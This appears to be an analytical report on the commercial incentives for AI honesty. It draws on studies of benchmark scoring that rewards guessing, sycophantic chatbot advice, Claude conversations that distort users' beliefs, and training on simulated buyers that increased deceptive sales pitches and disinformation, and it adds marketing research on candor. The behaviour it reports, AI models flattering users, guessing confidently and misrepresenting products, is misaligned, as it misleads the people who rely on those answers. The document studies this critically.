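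In an invented example, two models take a test of 100 questions, and both answer the same 70 correctly. On the other 30, the careful model answers "I don't know," while the bold one guesses and gets six right. The bold model wins by 76 points to 70, and the test deducts no points for its 24 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

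A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a certain fraction *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. Guessing then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > t.$$

With *t* at 0.5, the penalty for a mistake is one point. The bold model's score drops to 76 − 24 = 52, below the careful model's 70. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty is nine points, which might suit questions about drug doses.

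Benchmark scoring only partly explains why models make things up. Another cause is their initial training, in which they learn to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A company can therefore end up with an overconfident model even if users never rewarded overconfidence. The paper's argument about benchmarks also rests on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment that trains the same model under both scoring rules and measures the difference.

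Unlike benchmarks, users bear the consequences of wrong answers. Someone who pays a penalty because of a bad tax answer would much rather have read "I don't know". But a user who never discovers the mistake gives the wrong answer full credit, so she grades as generously as any benchmark.

### How often leading models guess

At least one widely used benchmark does penalize mistakes. AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), adds a point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged if the model declines to answer. This scoring matches the proposal of Kalai and colleagues with *t* set to 0.5.

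The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. In the invented test, the careful model's rate is 0% and the bold model's is 100%. The firm's results from autumn 2026 vary almost as widely. "Effort" in the table is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

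| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | 92% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 51% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

These differences suggest that developers have a good deal of control over guessing. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra without making the model less accurate. It is unclear from the figures whether a company chose its rate deliberately or had other priorities in training.

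A model with a low hallucination rate isn't necessarily the most useful one, because the rate ignores how many questions the model gets right. Suppose one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest. Its hallucination rate is 50%, but it is wrong on only 10% of the whole test. A second model with 40% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4% would be wrong on about 2% of the test, but it would decline to answer more than half the questions. Many people would reasonably choose the first model.

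The figures also don't show what customers reward, because people choose a model for its price, speed and programming ability as well as its candor. Google's release of Argon shows only that one large company was willing to sell a model that usually declines to answer when it doesn't know.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The evidence on agreement goes further, because researchers did ask people whether they would come back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the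 wrong. The models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version of GPT-4o that approved of their behavior or one that disapproved.

| Participants' ratings after the conversation | Approving chatbot compared with disapproving one |
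|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 10% lower |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | 8% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The 13% is a difference in average ratings, 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, not a 13% increase in the number of people who would return. Nobody checked whether people actually returned. Still, a company that collected these ratings in an A/B test would choose the approving chatbot on every measure of the product, even though it made people less willing to repair their relationships.

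The disapproving chatbot was not a good model of honesty, however. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same name that they told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". This fixed both verdicts before the participant typed anything. Some participants had probably behaved quite well in their conflicts and had good reason to dislike a chatbot that condemned them. An honest adviser would approve of some people, disagree with others and often say that it had heard only one side.

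The other two experiments partly answer this objection. Participants imagined themselves in situations from the Reddit forum in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either sided with the poster or agreed with the community. The disapproving reply was more plausibly the honest one here. Participants still rated the approving reply higher in quality, and in the first of the two experiments they rated their likelihood of using the AI again 13% higher. But criticism of an imaginary self is easier to dismiss, so neither design fully captures a candid conversation about a real mistake.

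Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their experiments compared the two extremes, so they don't show whether users would accept an assistant that disagrees only when it has good reason. That is the most commercially useful question for a company deciding how candid to make its product.

A warm, informal tone made no significant difference to how far the advice swayed people. This supports OpenAI's attempt to offer a friendly manner separately from agreement. Users may not notice the difference between friendliness and agreement, though. In the live conversations, people who talked to the approving chatbot called it objective or fair about as often as people who talked to the disapproving one.

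### Thumbs-up ratings in real conversations

People who use Claude also seem to like some conversations that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to search for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead her to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it declared a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's account, instead of explaining how little it could judge from one side.

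Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations and estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort users' beliefs, moral judgments or actions, depending on the subject. It studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average interaction.

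Users gave lower ratings when they noticed the harm. Some sent messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values in this way got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, scored above average, and most of those users kept believing it. Users can therefore reward a mistake that they haven't discovered.

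The study did not randomly assign some users a more careful answer to the same question, so nobody knows how they would have rated one. Users also rated whole conversations, so someone may have rated a conversation highly for its practical help even though it contained a rash judgment. People who rate a chatbot may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of model that stands in for people's ratings during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgment and generated 32 answers to each. They checked whether the answers the preference model scored highest were more likely to take over that judgment. Choosing answers by its scores made little difference in either direction.

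That result is mildly encouraging, because users' raw thumbs-up ratings favored such conversations. Anthropic had trained the preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset some of the bias in those ratings. But the preference model did not discourage the behavior either. The test could also have missed a modest effect, because the AI grader sometimes classified very similar answers differently.

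### Disclaimers on medical answers

The medical disclaimer, such as a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor, is probably the statement of limits that users know best. These disclaimers have almost vanished, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). The share of language models' answers to medical questions that included one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models interpreting mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

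The counts show that disclaimers disappeared, but not why. Repeated A/B testing could produce this pattern if users preferred answers without disclaimers. Developers may instead have decided that newer models were accurate enough to do without the reminder, or moved it from the answer to the edge of the screen. They may also have trained models to be brief, and a standard sentence at the end of an answer is easy to cut.

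It is also unclear how much users lost. A disclaimer that appears on every medical answer does not help anyone tell a sound answer from a dangerous one, and people soon learn to skip it. The researchers want disclaimers to be compulsory, but tailored to the seriousness of the case and the user's question. These would be more useful than the old ones. For example, a user can act on a warning that her symptoms could be an emergency and that the chatbot can't rule this out from a description.

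### Telling people they are talking to a machine

In an experiment that Luo and colleagues reported in 2019, more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. The chatbot sold as much as experienced staff when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less caring, although it sold effectively when customers didn't know. The disclosure was honest, but it may have put off customers whom the product suited. Revealing the chatbot's identity later in the call reduced the damage, but left customers under a false impression for part of the conversation.

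The 80% figure is a poor guide to AI products in 2026. Those customers had answered the phone and got a sales pitch from a machine. People who open ChatGPT or Claude have chosen to talk to an AI system, so telling them what it is does the company very little harm.

In a more recent experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 participants read advice about a conflict. AI wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI system had. Participants who believed the advice came from AI rated its quality 0.64 points lower on a seven-point scale, and their likelihood of returning 0.67 points lower.

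But the label did not protect participants from bad advice. Replies that took their side swayed them about as much whichever label the replies carried. In this case, disclosure reduced approval without making people noticeably more careful, which makes it hard to defend inside a company. Readers can't learn what is wrong with advice from a label that only identifies who wrote it. The experiment involved no purchase, so it can't show whether the sales penalty that Luo and colleagues found has shrunk.

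### Training a model to sell

In all these studies, people reacted to answers that already existed. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined what happens when a developer trains a model on an audience's choices. The two Stanford researchers had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write product sales pitches, political campaign statements and social media posts about news stories.

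For the sales task, El and Zou took 1,024 descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon. A model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, played the customers, who had different biographies. El and Zou then trained the first model to write pitches more like the winning ones. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to check whether each pitch misrepresented the product's description.

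El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but a small falsehood still appeared in one pitch for a watch case after training. Before training, the model did not mention what the case was made of. After the first kind of training, it wrote of "high-quality materials". After the second, it described soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description.

Their summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Those two numbers belong to different versions of the training, and "sales" means how often customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's. The results for the Llama model were:

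| Version of Llama | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 2.28% |
| Trained on winning pitches | 56.26% | 2.41% |
| Also trained on customers' thoughts | 55.93% | 2.60% |

The rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is a 14% increase, but it amounts to about three more misleading pitches per 1,000. If each product got one pitch, the standard error of that difference is about 0.7 percentage points, more than twice the difference. On its own, the headline result for sales could easily be due to chance.

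The Qwen model's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with the first kind of training, yet it won only 50.08% of its contests. If customers had been rewarding the false claims, the model should have sold more. Training may have made its writing less accurate without making it more persuasive.

The social media task gives stronger evidence that training on approval can reduce accuracy, at least in one model. After the second kind of training, Qwen won 57.5% of its contests, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. By the same rough calculation, that increase is about four times its standard error. In one post about a bombing, the trained model changed the news article's death toll of "at least 78" to 80.

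Llama's rate of disinformation on the same task, by contrast, fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even as it became more popular with the simulated audience, winning about 52% of its contests. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content in two models, and this was the only one of the ten combinations in which the harmful content became less common. Still, it shows that a model can learn to please an audience and become more accurate at the same time. Llama had started with far more errors than Qwen, so it may have had more room to improve.

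A simulated customer never receives the watch case, so it can't discover that the material is not silicone, return the product or warn a friend. Those consequences could not affect the training, just as they would be missing from a very short A/B test. El and Zou checked the simulated preferences against real people, who chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That is close to the simulated result, but it covers all the pitches together, and nobody measured whether people were more likely to choose the false ones.

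### The missing company test

None of this evidence comes from an A/B test in which an AI company added or removed a statement about limits or cost and changed nothing else. OpenAI's HH test came closest to testing candor this way, but the models it compared differed in many ways. Anthropic's Claude Code experiment changed what the $20 plan included, so it didn't test how clearly the company described the plan.

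A suitable test would be simple to run. The tax company could give all its new users the same assistant, but show half of them a screen listing the kinds of question it often gets wrong. AI companies may well have run many such tests without publishing the results. They have little reason to publish, since competitors could benefit from learning that a clear warning reduced sign-ups, and the Amazon and Credit Karma cases show that regulators may quote such tests in a complaint.

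Outsiders therefore can't quantify what an AI company loses by being frank. StubHub's 17% applies to ticket fees, and the 13% from the experiment on personal conflicts is a difference in stated intentions. A company that tells its staff that users won't tolerate a warning may have solid evidence or may never have checked.

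## When does honesty win?

Honesty could be profitable if customers who know what they are getting stay longer and buy more. Marketing researchers have studied this idea for decades, and a bank has tested it on nearly 400,000 people.

### Experience minus expectation

The argument rests on expectation-disconfirmation theory, which the marketing scholar Richard Oliver set out in 1980. It holds that people judge a product by comparing it with what they expected. In its simplest form,

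$$S = a + b(Q - E)$$

where *S* is satisfaction, *Q* is how good the product seems in use, *E* is how good the customer expected it to be, *b* is how much the gap matters to her and *a* is her satisfaction when there is no gap. An assistant that gets 80% of questions right will please someone who expected 70% and disappoint someone who expected 95%. Improving the assistant takes months, but the company can change its description today.

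Kopalle and Lehmann (2006), in *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market*, estimated a fuller version of this equation using answers from 196 shoppers who imagined having to buy an unfamiliar brand of car tire and then learned how long the tires had lasted. The gap between actual and expected mileage affected satisfaction more than twice as strongly as the actual mileage did. Disappointment also mattered more than pleasant surprise. They estimated that a tire lasting 10,000 miles less than a typical customer expected lowered her satisfaction by 1.05 points on a seven-point scale, while one lasting 10,000 miles more raised it by only 0.75.

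A competing idea, assimilation theory, holds that people see what they expect to see, so a company that boasts about its product can make it seem better in use. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people rated an interactive system higher after reading a positive review of it. Disappointment is probably a weaker check on claims about a tax assistant's accuracy, which users often can't verify, than on claims about tires.

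### How much should a new company promise?

Kopalle and Lehmann used their estimates to work out what mileage a company should advertise when it enters a market. A higher claim persuades more people to try the tires but leaves them less satisfied and less likely to buy again. If *D*<sub>1</sub> is the share of people who buy in the first period and *D*<sub>2</sub> the share who buy in the second, the company's revenue after production costs is proportional to

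$$D_1 + mD_2,$$

where *m* is the weight of later sales. In the main example, *m* is 3. The company does best by making tires that last 37,500 miles on average and advertising 45,000, an overstatement of 20%. The table shows other claims for the same tires at the same price, with profit in the model's own units.

| Advertised mileage | Buy in first period | Buy in second period | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
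| 20,000 | 25.3% | 41.5% | 7.60 |
| 30,000 | 26.4% | 42.1% | 7.76 |
| 40,000 | 27.3% | 42.3% | 7.85 |
| 50,000 | 28.3% | 41.9% | 7.84 |
| 60,000 | 29.4% | 41.1% | 7.76 |

An A/B test with first purchases as the primary metric would choose the 60,000-mile claim, even though the company would earn more by advertising 40,000. An accurate claim of 37,500 miles would earn only about 0.3% less than the most profitable exaggeration, based on interpolation between the table's rows. The model leaves out legal costs, so a small risk of a fine could make the accurate claim more profitable.

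Sellers are more tempted to exaggerate when customers are slow to change their minds after using the product, or when customers like it regardless of its quality, as they may with a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to. Exaggeration is less profitable when later sales matter more.

Kopalle and Lehmann also gave 111 business students eight scenarios and asked them what mileage to advertise for tires that would last between 28,000 and 52,000 miles. When the goal was long-run sales instead of first-year sales, the students advertised 5,195 fewer miles on average. The other four conditions, including how well known the brand was, each made less difference. A/B tests with short-term goals also favor bolder claims.

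### The toddler and the travel professional

Khadpe and colleagues tested the same tradeoff with what participants believed was a trip-planning chatbot. Trained customer-support workers typed the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the chatbot to each person. In the first experiment, some of the 140 participants read that the chatbot was modeled after a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". Others read that it was modeled after a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and a control group got no description.

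After planning a trip with a chatbot, people who had read a description that made it sound less competent rated their willingness to keep using it at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for those who had read one that made it sound more competent. The ranking reversed among 80 other people who read the descriptions but didn't use the chatbot. Their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the descriptions that made it sound more competent and 1.50 for the others.

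A company that tested sign-ups would therefore choose the professional, while one that tested the share of subscribers who stayed would choose the toddler. Neither test alone shows which description would bring in more lasting customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 visitors see each description. If 300 try the professional and 40% of them stay, the company gains 120 lasting users. If 100 try the toddler and 60% stay, it gains 60, and it would still gain fewer than 120 if all 100 stayed.

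Calling a capable chatbot a toddler isn't honest either. In a second experiment, people who had read no description judged the chatbot about as competent as a "recent graduate", making that the most accurate of the labels tested. Yet people who had read that label were hardly more willing to continue (3.45) than those who expected a trained professional (3.35). Only the toddler label did clearly better, at 4.42. The study is therefore better evidence for underselling a product than for describing it accurately.

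Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people by describing the AI as competent, then lowering their expectations as soon as the conversation begins. A disappointed user of a free chatbot loses a minute or two, but a paying user learns about the limits only after she has subscribed, when the information can no longer help her decide whether to buy.

### Preparing users for errors

A company can also describe specific weaknesses. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests and deliberately made it right only half the time. In earlier trials, people had expected about 75% accuracy. The researchers tried three ways of preparing users: a gauge showing the 50% accuracy, examples of how the assistant made its decisions, and a slider that let users choose between more detections and fewer false alarms.

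Even an exact number does not fully replace what people already believe. The gauge lowered their expectations by about 12 percentage points, but they still expected the assistant to be right more than half the time.

In the main experiment, participants handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant, both of which were right half the time. One version's errors were mostly false alarms, and the other's were mostly missed requests. Users thought the version with more false alarms was more accurate, probably because they could ignore a wrong highlight but had to schedule the meeting by hand when the assistant missed a request.

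Preparing users helped only with the version that missed requests. Average acceptance of that version, a combined rating of how useful people found it and whether they would use it again, rose from 4.56 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale. Acceptance didn't change significantly for the other version, or for the two versions together. This fits the theory, since people who won't be disappointed don't need preparing. But the positive result comes from only 81 people, and the researchers looked at the versions separately after finding no overall effect.

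Both of these AI studies predate ChatGPT, lasted minutes and measured what people said they would do. *Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about such answers. In online experiments, people said they would pay off more of a credit card bill if the minimum payment was less visible. The same change in a real payment app did not increase payments over six statements, often because customers did not have the cash.

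The 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues also relied on stated intentions, and participants preferred the chatbot that took their side. Lowering expectations of a chatbot may therefore make people more forgiving of its mistakes without making them welcome its criticism.

### A bank that listed its cards' drawbacks

The best evidence that candor benefits companies comes from real customers of Commonwealth Bank, a large Australian bank. According to a blog post by Roberto (2020), the bank's website showed visitors one of two versions of its credit card offers. One highlighted each card's best features, and the other also mentioned key drawbacks that companies tend to put in the fine print.

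*Improving Customer Compatibility with Tradeoff Transparency*, by Buell and Choi, reports results for 393,036 people. Stating each card's drawbacks had no significant effect on how many people opened an account, but it changed which cards they chose. Customers who had seen the drawbacks spent 9.9% more a month. They were also less likely to pay late, so the extra spending does not seem to have come from people taking on debts they couldn't manage. Their cancellation rate was 20.5% lower, which means that if ten in every hundred customers would normally cancel, about eight would after seeing the drawbacks.

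A test that counted only new accounts would have shown no difference and given the bank no reason to mention the drawbacks. The benefit appeared over the following months and was greatest for people who had already used credit cards. They spent 19.2% more and were 33.7% less likely to have left after nine months. Experienced customers may have found it easier to relate the drawbacks to their own habits.

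StubHub lost about 17% of its revenue by showing its fees early, while the bank apparently lost nothing. One likely reason is that customers put off by one of the bank's cards could choose another that suited them better, and then use it more. StubHub's customers could also switch, but to a cheaper seat that earned the company less.

The benefits shrank when the bank offered financial incentives for choosing particular cards, perhaps because some people picked a card for the bonus and paid less attention to its drawbacks. AI companies that discount their subscriptions could run into the same problem.

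The later results cover only people who opened accounts, so disclosing the drawbacks may have changed who joined as well as which card they chose. Either effect would benefit the bank, but the experiment doesn't prove that candor makes a given customer more loyal. Harvard Business School funded the research, except for the bank's own costs, and the bank had previously paid Buell for teaching.

### Showing what a bowl of soup costs to make

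Companies can also be open about their own costs. Mohan, Buell and John (2020), in *Lifting the Veil*, tested this in a university cafeteria that sold chicken noodle soup for $4.95. A sign beside the soup listed its ingredients. In one of the two hour-long lunch shifts each day, the sign also showed the cost of each ingredient and of the labor, which totaled $4.12.

Over 50 hours and 9,227 transactions, the share of customers who bought the soup rose from 2.3% to 2.8%. That 21.1% increase amounts to only about two dozen extra bowls if each sign was up for half the transactions. The result was statistically significant only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for an increase rather than a change in either direction. The sign also drew attention to the $3.23 spent on labor, which may have had its own effect.

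An online experiment gives firmer support. When 509 people chose between gift cards for two clothing companies, 54.7% picked Everlane if they saw only a picture of its backpack, and 70.8% did if they also saw what the backpack cost to make. In another experiment, with a chocolate bar, Mohan and colleagues found that people trusted a brand more when it revealed its costs, and that this trust explained most of the increase in their interest in buying. The researchers suggest that people value the gesture because companies usually keep such figures secret. Revealing the cost of a T-shirt made people more interested in buying it when the company volunteered the information, but not when regulations required it.

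These costs were flattering, however. The soup sign showed that the cafeteria kept only 83 cents a bowl, before staff benefits and other expenses. It gave nobody a reason to think the soup was wrong for them. A tax company that admits its assistant can't handle business income may earn the same kind of trust, but it also gives visitors with business income a reason not to subscribe.

### Notices that people ignore

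In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that legally required disclosures rarely help people make better decisions. People see too many notices to read them all, and those who do read one may not understand it. If they are right, an honest page may tie in an A/B test only because nobody noticed the disclosure.

The bank experiment shows how a company can check whether customers use a notice about drawbacks. Sign-ups did not change significantly, but people chose different cards, so at least some of them must have read the drawbacks and acted on them. If they had also chosen the same mix of cards as before, the notice would probably have been useless. A company with only one product can't make this comparison and would have to ask new customers what they understood.

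The form of a notice also matters. UNSW BusinessThink's *How a bank text message reduces high-cost credit card transactions* describes a field experiment with 325,195 accounts at a major Australian bank, in which a text message changed how customers used their cards. A message about a cost the customer will probably face is harder to overlook than a paragraph in a contract. In Kocielnik's experiment, people looked at the material about the email assistant for only 15 seconds on average, so a short notice can work if it concerns a problem they are about to face.

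Making a notice easier to read does not help everyone. Dilip Soman, who studies consumer decisions, found that a clear table of credit card terms helps people who plan to borrow, because it draws their attention to interest rates and fees. But he says in UNSW BusinessThink's *Too much information?* that displaying borrowing costs prominently may backfire for people who use a card only for convenience. They may focus on a cost they will never incur.

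Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies better to a standard warning that a chatbot can make mistakes than to a warning about a specific limit that a customer can act on.

### Which AI products meet the conditions?

Honesty is most likely to be profitable when customers keep coming back, because the company then has more future sales to lose. That is true of general chatbots and programming assistants, which many people use every day, but not of a tax assistant that people open once a year. Repeat use isn't enough by itself, however, since even StubHub's most frequent visitors spent about 15% more when the fees appeared late.

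Customers also have to notice when the product falls short. Kopalle and Lehmann's *The Effects of Advertised and Observed Quality* reports two computer-controlled experiments in which shoppers changed their expectations more in response to the quality they observed than to the quality advertised, and accepted bad news more readily than good. A programmer learns within seconds that generated code won't run, and a subscriber who hits an unexpected usage limit notices almost as quickly. AI products therefore meet this condition for prices, usage limits and work that users can check, but often not for advice.

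If leaving is easy, a misled buyer cancels early and brings in little money. Many AI subscriptions run month to month, and people can try several free chatbots at once. But a subscription that renews automatically can continue after a customer loses interest, and people may hesitate to leave an assistant that remembers their earlier conversations. The users who felt they had lost a friend when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o would not have found switching easy.

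A company that sells several products, like the bank with its cards, risks less by being frank about each one. AI companies have this advantage when they describe usage limits, because a customer who learns that the $20 plan is too small for her may buy a larger one. The advantage is smaller when they admit errors. If none of a company's models can reliably answer her question about business taxes, the company has no better product to sell her.

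Finally, the company has to keep measuring after the first sale. AI companies can do this easily because their users log in, which lets the company see who returns and who cancels. Longer measurement would probably help honest price pages more than honest answers, since OpenAI was already measuring return visits when it tested HH, and the flattering model still won.

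## Which measurements would stop honesty from losing?

As well as tracking customers after the first sale, a company has to find out what people think they are getting and whether they are right.

### Asking new subscribers what they bought

The most direct method is a comprehension check. The company picks new subscribers at random from both arms of an A/B test. Before charging them, it asks what the plan costs, whether it renews and what the assistant cannot do. The company can then use informed sign-ups as its primary metric, counting only the people who pass.

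That count is a little too strict. An employee with a simple tax return may not know that the assistant can't handle business income, but she loses nothing by not knowing. To correct for this, the company could tell everyone who answers wrong what the right answer is and let them cancel immediately, free of charge. Those who cancel were misled, and the company can count the rest as informed.

In the earlier invented example, 1,500 of the vague page's 5,000 subscribers were misled. If they all leave when they learn the facts, both pages have 3,500 informed subscribers and the vague page loses its lead. If only 1,000 were misled, and the honest page put off 500 people the product suited, the vague page keeps 4,000 informed subscribers to the honest page's 3,500, and the company should rewrite the honest page's warning.

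The company should question only a sample of people, because the questions themselves disclose information. If everyone were asked, the test would no longer measure what people learn from the page alone.

Some financial companies already check whether customers understand what they are told. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026), a review by the UK's financial regulator, describes one that tests new product communications on vulnerable customers and rewrites them until the customers recall at least 80% of the key points. A smaller company phones people after the sale to ask about their monthly payments and what to do if they fall behind. Several others treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as proof that customers had understood, which the regulator considers unreliable.

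A score of 80% is hard to reach. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports an experiment in which 1,812 people saw a checkout page for a T-shirt and answered eight questions about the terms. When the page only linked to the terms, they got 3.4 right on average. A short question-and-answer summary raised the average to 4.6, a 36% improvement but still less than 60% correct. Participants knew questions were coming and earned money for right answers, so ordinary shoppers would probably do worse. The summary did not significantly change their trust in the shop or their interest in buying from it.

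A team that knows the questions in advance can print the facts they cover in bold and bury the others. In the T-shirt experiment, people who saw a summary scored 81% higher on the terms it covered and no lower on the rest, so emphasizing some information doesn't have to make people miss the rest. But the designers of that summary weren't trying to hide anything. Someone outside the product team should choose the questions and change them from time to time.

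### Refunds, cancellations and unused accounts

A company can also look for signs of regret in its own records. For each arm, it counts the subscribers who ask for a refund, cancel early or pay for months without using the product. Before the test begins, it sets a tracking period of, say, 90 days, and it delays the final decision until that period is over.

A newspaper experiment shows why unused accounts matter. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports on trial offers made to 1.4 million readers of a European newspaper. Some trials turned into paid subscriptions unless the reader canceled, while others ended unless the reader renewed. The auto-renewing offer reduced subscriptions by 35% during the promotion. Just after the trial, readers in that group spent 20–38% more of their days subscribed, but after a year the order had reversed. Over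 the whole period, readers who had seen the auto-renewing offer were 23% less likely to subscribe at all.

A company that compared subscriptions a month or two after the trial would have chosen auto-renewal. It could have spotted the problem in its usage records, because the extra subscribers hardly visited the newspaper's website. Miller and colleagues estimate that a paying subscriber who no longer wanted the newspaper had an 85% chance of failing to cancel in any given month. At that rate, 38% of these subscribers would still be paying after six months. The experiment varied the terms but not how clearly the newspaper stated them, so it doesn't show how much business a company would lose by stating them clearly.

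The result also depends on whom the company counts. Readers who took the auto-renewing trial were 1,200% more likely to later pay for at least a month than readers who took the other trial, but that comparison leaves out everyone who declined the trial because it auto-renewed. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a similar problem at Microsoft. After a team moved a block of links higher on the MSN home page, clicks on the block rose by 74%, but its click rate fell by 40% because users saw it three times as often.

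Regret rates can mislead in the same way. If a new page raises the number of subscribers from 1,000 to 1,500 and the number who regret paying from 40 to 55, the regret rate falls from 4% to 3.7% even though 15 more people regret paying. The company should report the number of regretful buyers per visitor as well as their share of subscribers.

The easiest way to game these measures is to make refunds and cancellations difficult. Unused accounts are harder to disguise, although a team could count opening an email as use.

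### How many people to ask

Suppose 4% of subscribers regret signing up, and the company wants to know whether a new page raises this to 5%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of answers it needs in each arm:

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 95% standard. Here,

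$$n = \frac{16 \times 0.045 \times 0.955}{0.01^2} \approx 6{,}900.$$

If the company can measure regret from its refund records, it needs about 6,900 subscribers in each arm. If it has to send a survey and only 5% of people reply, it must survey about 138,000 subscribers in each arm. At the tax company's sign-up rate of 4.4%, getting that many subscribers would take more than three million visitors per arm. The largest chatbot companies could manage this, but a small one would have to look for bigger changes, such as a doubling of regret from 4% to 8%, which takes about 560 answers per arm to detect.

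A large survey can still give the wrong result if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose the company surveys 10,000 subscribers from each page, and 500 from the vague page and 400 from the clear page regret signing up. The reply rate is 5%, except among regretful subscribers from the vague page, where it is 3% because many have canceled and delete the company's emails. The survey then finds regret among 15 of 490 respondents from the vague page (3.1%) and 20 of 500 from the clear page (4.0%), which makes the vague page look better.

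The company would do better to phone a few hundred of the people who did not reply, or pay them to answer, than to send more surveys. More surveys would make the estimate more precise but just as biased. The company can also check whether people who replied had canceled as often as everyone else.

### Is the assistant as accurate as people think?

Refunds are a poor guide to accuracy, because many users never discover a wrong answer. The company could instead ask new users how many answers out of ten they expect to be right, then have accountants grade a sample of their answers from the next month. If users expect nine and the accountants find that seven are right, the company has oversold its assistant. Asking users to grade the answers themselves would be cheaper, but they might miss the errors and still say nine.

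Researchers have compared users' expectations with known accuracy, as in the email assistant experiment, but using the gap between the two to decide whether to launch is only a proposal. A company could shrink the gap by underselling its product, so the rule should limit both overestimates and underestimates.

Developers can measure a model's calibration before any customer uses it. They group its answers by how confident it claims to be and compare each group's average confidence, *c*, with the share that is right, *a*. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

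$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 600 answers, and 75% of them are right. It assigns 50% confidence to another 400, and half of them are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

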